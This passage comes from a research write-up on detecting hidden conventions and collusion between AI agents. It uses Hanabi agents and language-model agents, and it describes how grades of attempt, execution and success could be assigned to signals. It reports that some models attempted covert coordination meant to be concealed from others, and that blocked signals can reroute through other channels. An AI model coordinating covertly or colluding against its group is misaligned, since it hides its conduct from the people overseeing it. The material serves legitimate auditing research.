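A partner can convey information even when the gap is zero. An agent that plays a card only when literal information shows it is safe has a gap of exactly zero, whatever its partner's hints reveal. Positive and negative gaps can also cancel out. When a level-1 agent played with a level-5 partner, its overall gap was 0.1 points because small positive gaps for the other cards offset a gap of −19.5 points for cards that no hint had touched. A positive gap can also arise without a shared convention, since a partner who prefers to hint playable cards produces one too.

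If the inspector can control the agents as they play, she can block a suspected convention and see how much their score drops. Fukushima and Puphal stopped level-5 agents from playing a card immediately after a colour hint about it. The average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but the agents made many of the same plays a turn later, still with a low failure rate. Blocking eight narrower situations one at a time lowered the score by a total of 0.77 points, whereas blocking all eight together lowered it by 1.84. An inspector who removes one convention and sees little change therefore can't conclude that it was unimportant, because the same information may have reached the partner another way.

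Developers can instead try to prevent arbitrary conventions from forming during training. Level 1 of off-belief learning nearly eliminates the convention gap, but it scores about three points lower in self-play than level 4. *A Principle of Targeted Intervention for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes another approach, which steers one of two Hanabi agents towards a convention people already use, such as giving hints to save 5s.

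A documented convention gives the auditor something to check, but agents may still develop others alongside it. The documentation also has to match what the agents learn. The paper describes its other example, "the chop", as discarding the newest unhinted card, but H-Group players use that name for the oldest. An action's effects still carry information under either approach.

### Grading the evidence

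*Colosseum* (2026) argues that auditors looking for collusion in groups of language-model agents need to analyse messages and actions together. It specifies the group's intended joint goal and measures how far the agents fall short of it. This can expose agents that harm the group's performance by pursuing a private goal. It would not expose a signal that does no such harm, and signals between cooperative agents normally help the group.

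Gu and colleagues grade each episode on whether an agent attempted a behaviour, carried it out, and achieved the intended result. Each answer can be yes, no or not enough evidence. A language model judges the transcript, and software checks the game state where it can. Only a positive result from the software overrides the model's judgement, because many behaviours leave no trace that a simple check can find.

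These grades could be adapted to action signals as follows:

| Evidence | Grade it could support |
|---|---|
| Alice's hint changes with Bob's hidden card, and she stops making this distinction if he can't see her hints | Attempt |
| Bob also plays a different card when the inspector changes only the hint he sees | Execution |
| The team also scores more than it does when the hint can't inform Bob | Success |
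| In one recorded game, Alice gave a red hint and Bob played his newest card | Not enough evidence |

For a trained policy, "attempt" means only that the behaviour is a signal, not that the agent had a conscious aim.

Gu and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.7, on six behaviours. One was covert coordination, which they define as using hidden or indirect signals, in messages or actions, to coordinate while concealing this from others. The models attempted it in 13.3% of episodes, the lowest rate of the six. In the seven scenarios with a matching control game, the rate was no higher than in the controls. The researchers suggest that some scenarios may have discouraged attempts by explicitly forbidding secret coordination.

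Covert coordination was also the hardest behaviour to grade. Of its 360 episodes, 96 (27%) had no usable label, the largest share for any of the behaviours. The reported rate excludes these episodes rather than treating them as cases without coordination.

A label can also be wrong because the agent misunderstood the game. In one generated game, where players chose berths on a grid, a model repeatedly mistook the number of players in a berth for information about payoffs. It concluded that an ally had betrayed it, when another player had entered the same berth. Its later attempts to recruit partners were based on that mistake, so a grader who saw only those attempts would have misjudged what the model was responding to.
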